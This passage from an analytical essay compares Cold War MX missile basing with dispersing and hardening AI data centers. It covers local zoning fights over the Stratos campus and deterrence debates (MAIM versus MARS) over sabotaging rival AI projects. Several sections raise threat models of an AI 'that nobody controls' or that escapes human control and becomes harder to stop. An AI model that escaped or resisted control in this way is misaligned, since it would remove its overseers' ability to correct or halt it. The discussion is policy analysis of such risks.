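| Security argument | Protecting missiles from a Soviet attack | Competing with China and supplying the military |

By these figures, Stratos would need about 310 years to use as much water as the MX. But the MX would have drawn its water from many valleys, while Stratos would take it from one area beside a shrinking lake.

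The federal government had more direct power over MX basing than it has over private data centers. It controlled most of the land, and neither Nevada nor Utah had a veto. A private data center needs local zoning approval in many places, along with state air and water permits. The federal government could put data centers on military bases, where local zoning generally doesn't apply, or Congress could pass a law to override local restrictions. But legal authority wasn't enough to get the MX shelters built, because the president also needed the support of senators and voters from the states that would host them.

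In Utah, a state agency let the developer avoid much of the usual local process. This led to approval within weeks, but also contributed to three election defeats and a proposal to limit the agency's powers. The next developer will probably find it harder to build in Box Elder County than O'Leary did.

The appeal to national security has not persuaded many residents. O'Leary has argued that the country needs the campus to compete with China and that the Pentagon might use it. Larsen told On Point that people in the county have trouble seeing how AI benefits them and doubt the military is short of money. O'Leary also accused two Utah progressive groups of acting for the Chinese government, then admitted he had no evidence. The MX, by contrast, had a clear military purpose that its opponents could weigh against its drawbacks.

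### More sites and more neighbors

A developer that wants ten sites instead of one needs ten communities to accept them. Suppose each community has an 80 percent chance of approving a site, and that they decide independently. The chance that ten particular communities all approve is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. But a developer can usually choose its sites, so it can apply in more places than it needs. The table gives the chance of getting at least ten approvals.

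| Applications | If each has an 80% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 13 | 75% | 97% |
| 15 | 94% | More than 99% |

A developer that applies for 15 small sites is more likely to win approval for ten of them than for one large campus with an 80 percent chance of approval. Dispersal can therefore protect a project from a local veto as well as from an attack, though the developer has to pay for the extra applications and hearings.

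The estimate is optimistic because communities don't decide independently. Opponents share methods, and some of the Stratos water protests used text copied from activism apps. A state can also pause every large project at once, as New York and Texas have. A developer would need sites in several states to reduce that risk. Air Force planners considered a similar split for the MX, with some shelters in Nevada and Utah and the rest in Texas and New Mexico. That would have eased the burden on each region but brought two more states into the dispute.

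An AI developer that loses one of ten data centers to protests still has nine useful ones, whereas the Air Force's shelter system would have been nearly worthless without most of its shelters. Stratos gave up half its land without abandoning the project.

Smaller sites may also provoke less opposition. Representative Paul Cutler, who is working on Utah's new rules, said that smaller data centers lack the "outsize impact" of those above 100 megawatts (Banta 2026, *What counts as a large data center?*). Splitting a gigawatt among 11 sites would keep each one below that size. Box Elder County's much stricter new limit allows only data centers that need less than 10 megawatts and use less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, so a gigawatt would take more than 100 sites.

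Small sites are not necessarily better for the region as a whole. Box Elder's limits work out to about one acre-foot per megawatt, while O'Leary's company says Stratos would need about 0.13. If small sites used their full allowance, they would use nearly eight times as much water as Stratos for the same power. They would also have more neighbors in total. The area within three miles of a small data center, the distance in Politico's poll, is about 28 square miles, and for ten widely separated ones it is about 280.

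Each community would also get less in return. Cutler's figures suggest that a 250-megawatt data center produces at least $25 million a year in taxes. At the same rate, a 10-megawatt site would bring in about $1 million, which local officials may not think is worth a dispute with residents. A reserve site with few chips would bring in even less, since much of the tax revenue depends on its equipment. Like the council in Milford, officials might want the main campus but not the reserve site.

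Developers could make up for this by paying communities directly, using less water or sharing the cost of new power lines. They would also do better to explain their plans early. Cutler said the data center projects going well in Utah had spent a lot of time informing local officials before asking for a decision. Box Elder residents were angry partly because officials had discussed Stratos for months without telling them.

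Openness is harder for a project that disperses for security, because the public documents that reassure neighbors, such as building plans and water applications, would also help an attacker. A government that paid for extra sites to protect AI training would have to tell each community why an enemy might attack it. Most objections to Stratos concern water, heat, land and the approval process. After the attacks of 2026, however, residents near a strategically important data center could reasonably share the Nevadans' fear of becoming a target.

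## Whether a protected AI project makes rivals safer or less safe

American planners wanted survivable missiles partly because they thought such missiles made war less likely. If neither side could destroy the other's forces, neither would gain by attacking first. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think nearly the opposite about AI, that rivals are safer while each can sabotage the other's projects. If they are right, a government that dispersed or hardened its data centers could provoke the attack it feared.

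### Why strategists wanted both sides' missiles to survive

In a severe crisis, a leader may consider attacking simply out of fear that the enemy is about to. Let F be the damage the leader's country would suffer in a war it started, S the damage in a war the enemy started, and p the chance that the enemy will attack. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first makes sense only when:

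p × S > F

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first. If striking first would cut the damage to 50, the country's leader has reason to attack once the estimated chance of a rival attack exceeds 50 percent. If both countries' forces would mostly survive an attack, striking first might cut the damage only to 95, and the leader would have to be 95 percent sure that the rival would attack. Each leader's estimate also depends on how frightened the other seems, so a false alarm can lead to war when both sides' forces are vulnerable.

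Hobson gave an example in which both sides would be safe without new construction, because either attacker would disarm itself faster than it disarmed its enemy. Suppose deep arms cuts left the United States with 500 single-warhead ICBMs and the Soviet Union with 1,000, all in ordinary silos. The Soviets could destroy all but 25 of the American missiles, but only by firing all their own ICBMs. If the Americans attacked, they would use up all their submarine warheads and still leave 200 Soviet ICBMs.

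The President's Commission on Strategic Forces was concerned about safety on one side only, writing that if the Soviets could destroy the whole range of American strategic targets and the United States could not do the same to Soviet targets, the situation would be "extremely unstable over the long run".

### The MX as a target and a threat

The MX fitted this argument badly. A missile with ten warheads in a vulnerable silo was a tempting target, and its warheads were accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. In a crisis, Soviet leaders would have had reason to fire early, both to destroy the MX and to use their own missiles before the MX destroyed them.

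The New Yorker's *Notes and Comment* (1983) argued that the commission had recommended two missiles with conflicting purposes: the MX, which would give the United States a first-strike capacity, and a small single-warhead missile that was its opposite in almost every respect. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, rejected the charge against the MX in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, asking why anyone should consider the Soviet ability to destroy silos compatible with stability but a much smaller American one destabilizing. The Reagan administration went further, telling Congress in *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* that putting the MX in existing silos would improve the prospects for global stability.

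The commission argued that 100 MX missiles would not threaten stability because they carried too few warheads to attack all the Soviet ICBMs. That is true, but they could still have threatened most of the Soviet land-based warheads. With two warheads for each silo, the missiles' 1,000 warheads could cover 500 of the nearly 1,400 Soviet launchers. If the United States chose the 308 ten-warhead SS-18s and 192 of the six-warhead SS-19s, those 500 silos would hold about 4,200 warheads, around four-fifths of the Soviet land-based total. Even the 50 missiles that the Air Force eventually deployed could have covered 250 SS-18s.

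Kissinger had a point that a one-sided threat was dangerous, but matching it gave both countries a reason to fire first. The commission wanted both countries to move eventually toward missiles that were less attractive targets. It expected the MX to meet immediate needs and encourage the Soviets to make that change.

Hiding the MX missile in shelters would have made it harder for the Soviets to destroy, but the missile could still have destroyed their silos. A well-protected AI project might likewise leave a rival unable to stop something it had good reason to fear.

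### The case for leaving AI projects vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. A country that had it alone might invent weapons or defenses that canceled its rivals' nuclear deterrents, a lead that strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could not rely on the leader's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would rather risk a conflict than accept the lead. The leader, knowing this, would rather slow down or negotiate than see its project wrecked or start a war.

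In this view, the danger is greatest when a country lets AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion". It might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls.

They deny that they are calling for attacks on data centers. They say that states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, and that governments should make its use more predictable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, list the main steps:

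- Governments should make clear which AI activities would provoke a response, and keep discussing those limits as the technology changes.
- They should agree on an escalation ladder, so that mild sabotage comes before severe sabotage and gives the other side a chance to stop.
- They should avoid hardening projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.
- They should let rivals check what their data centers are doing, through measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections.

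Remote siting fits the same plan because an attacker could destroy a remote data center without killing the people of a city. Ranchers near a proposed campus would still be at risk, so this argument is unlikely to persuade them.

A reader defending MAIM in the comments on a critical article suggested that if training came to need less centralized compute, states that valued mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralized anyway. This would have seemed strange to missile planners, who looked for basing that would help their missiles survive an attack.

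Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, so they don't think it matters much if the victim can't identify the saboteur. They also think a country that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. But that signal would be hard to read, because companies also spread training across sites when no single site has enough power.

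### Whether sabotage can do the job

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this system would be stable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country could advance its AI in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that vague threats can work too. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no country has taken down the American power grid.

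The reply is only partly convincing. An attack on a power grid is sudden and obvious, whereas the automation of research is gradual. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that its early stages have arguably begun, since AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A rival would have to decide when the agents had gone from "crucial" to "fully autonomous", probably without access to the company's internal records.

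Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, compares detecting a rival's superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from that test on paper filters, yet some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe the result. No such sampling will detect superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues that detection is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

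Rivals could also doubt that sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a company can rebuild a data center or move a run elsewhere, and that cyberattacks alone may not be enough. Rehman and two colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, add that a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. That argument seems too strong for missile strikes, because a company that stops a training run can still use its tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips for something else, but not if a strike destroys them. The argument applies better to quiet sabotage that spoils a run and leaves the chips intact.

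Escalation is the hardest problem. The 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even the milder forms of sabotage would be a grave risk for China. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the chance of American dominance to the chance of nuclear war. American leaders would then give little weight to China's threat of sabotage.

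Ordinary security improvements could make all this worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic options and research questions, notes that projects would need security strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. Nobody knows how to aim for that level, and companies have strong reasons to exceed it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be missiles, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". A government might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that the decisive training run was inside. Almost everyone recommends better software security for other reasons, but it would remove the milder forms of sabotage that MAIM relies on and leave only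 the most extreme.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and a shared understanding of escalation. It would also keep open the possibility of an outright American victory in the race, which is what MAIM's supporters fear.

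### The case for redundancy on both sides

A proposal called Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS) goes further toward protection. It borrows from computer security, where no defense is perfect and the aim is to make an attack not worth the effort. Countries would harden their data centers and spread them widely, eventually beyond Earth. The proposal treats the belief that second place means permanent defeat as the most pressing danger, because that belief gives whoever is behind a reason to strike. That reason would disappear if a strike could achieve little.

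MARS assumes that the race will continue and that governments are unlikely to regulate it together. It also relies on developers keeping copies of their finished models elsewhere, so that destroying a building accomplishes little. The proposal concedes that making AI harder to destroy could make a system that escaped human control harder to stop, and recommends close observation as a partial remedy.

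A simple condition shows where MARS and MAIM part ways. Let q be the chance that a rival's project, left alone, will produce a decisive advantage, and D the harm of living under that advantage. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when:

q × s × D > W

If D is 100 and W is 20, an attack with an 80 percent chance of success (s) looks worthwhile once q exceeds 25 percent. Protection that lowers s to 30 percent raises that threshold to 67 percent. If s falls to 10 percent, no value of q is high enough. This is the sound part of MARS, and it requires only that an attack be unlikely to work, not that it cost more than the defenses.

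Supporters of MAIM would object that q is not fixed. A developer that no longer fears sabotage may move faster and take more risks, so protection could raise q while lowering s. The attack might not happen, but the outcome the rival feared would be more likely. MARS does not resolve this objection unless a lead in AI matters less than both sides think.

### Missiles wait and training runs advance

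Protecting a missile preserves the existing balance, because a missile that survives another year in its silo can do the same things it could do the year before. A training run that survives another month produces a better model, which may help to build the next one, so protecting the run allows the balance to change. This difference is the main reason not to apply the missile planners' conclusion directly to AI.

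How much a protected AI project threatens rivals depends on whether a lead in AI can become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could catch up by imitation or theft. If so, a protected project would be no more alarming than any other protected industrial site. But if an intelligence recursion could open a huge gap in months, supporters of MAIM would be right to worry.

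Shared danger might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race, includes a "cancellation effect". In the simplest version, a catastrophe would do harm of size C to every country, whoever built the dangerous system. A country that builds the system gets the prize minus C, while one that lets its rival build it gets no prize and still loses C. Building is therefore better by the value of the prize, whatever the size of C. Each country races as long as it expects the other to go ahead and the prize goes almost entirely to the winner. Under those assumptions, making a country's project safe from sabotage would remove one of its few remaining reasons to hold back.

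An attack on compute also achieves less than an attack on missiles. A nuclear war may last only hours, which is too short to replace a destroyed missile, whereas a country can replace destroyed chips. Suppose a country's compute triples every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but doesn't delay the construction of new sites. After t years the country would have 3^t − 0.9 times its original compute, instead of 3^t. It would return to its original level in about seven months. A project that needed three times that level would have it after about 15 months instead of 12.

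These figures favor the defender, but investors might refuse to pay for more targets, and an attacker could return or strike the factories that make the chips. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, so striking them could start the war that everyone was trying to avoid. Still, an attacker should expect to delay the project rather than end it. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal just before an intelligence recursion but very little several years earlier, when a rival would also have less evidence that it needed to act.

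Stolen copies of a model's weights, or parameters, also survive an attack on the building. Theft may make an attack less likely, since a rival with the leader's model is no longer far behind. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where five would stop the most determined states. Better security would keep models away from terrorists, but it would also prevent rivals from catching up through theft, the least violent way to do so.

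Most data centers serve the public, so an attack on them would look like an attack on ordinary life. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless. Rehman also sees a weakness, because private companies own the most important American AI sites and the US government has not clearly said which it would defend. Declaring some sites off limits could deter an attack without reinforcing them or building more, but it would also show rivals which ones mattered.

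### Both sides protected, or only one

The table shows what each position implies. The entries for Wildeford and Delaney and for MARS are partly inferences, because neither works through both cases.

| Position | Both sides protected | Only one side protected |
|---|---|---|
| Missile planners | Neither gains by striking first | The exposed side fears an attack and may act early |
| MAIM | Neither can stop the other, so both race | The exposed side sees a bid for dominance and may attack before the protection is ready |
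| Wildeford and Delaney | Sabotage is too unreliable to be a credible threat | The protected side might win outright, at the risk of war |
| MARS | An attack is not worth its cost | The exposed side remains a tempting target |

All four positions treat one-sided protection as dangerous, and the condition for an attack shows why the danger comes early. Suppose a rival puts q at 50 percent. While the project is exposed, s is 80 percent, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40, twice its cost of 20. Once protection has lowered s to 30 percent, the attack is worth only 15, less than its cost. A rival that sees the protection going up knows that an attack will stop being worthwhile once it is in place. Because the largest sites take nearly two years to build, the rival may feel pressure to attack for much of that time.

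Rivals' safety also depends on which side is protected. If the leading country protects its project, the trailing country has the strongest motive to attack but may have little ability to. If the trailing country protects its own, it can sabotage the leader's project without fearing sabotage in return, and the leader would have to threaten some other kind of retaliation. That threat is more dangerous because it would take the conflict beyond AI.

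Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think neither kind of attack is likely soon. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody can be sure an attack would eliminate a rival's program. But they add that if a rival were clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. A government that wanted to disperse its compute would therefore do better to start while few people believed the race was about to be decided.

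When both sides' AI projects are protected, the disagreement is over whether being unable to stop a rival is worse than being tempted to try. The case against relying on sabotage is fairly strong, because it requires rivals to see each other's progress clearly, agree on limits and carry out attacks without starting a war. The case that mutual protection would be safe is weaker, because protection removes the temptation to attack without limiting what either side builds. It would be less alarming with some of the transparency that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want, so that each country could see that the other was not using its protection to automate AI research secretly.

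States may not have this choice for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and distributed training to reduce the need for large data centers, which would end the vulnerability that MAIM depends on even if no one tried to end it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can set up something easier to verify. Governments would therefore have to reach an agreement while there were still large data centers to inspect.
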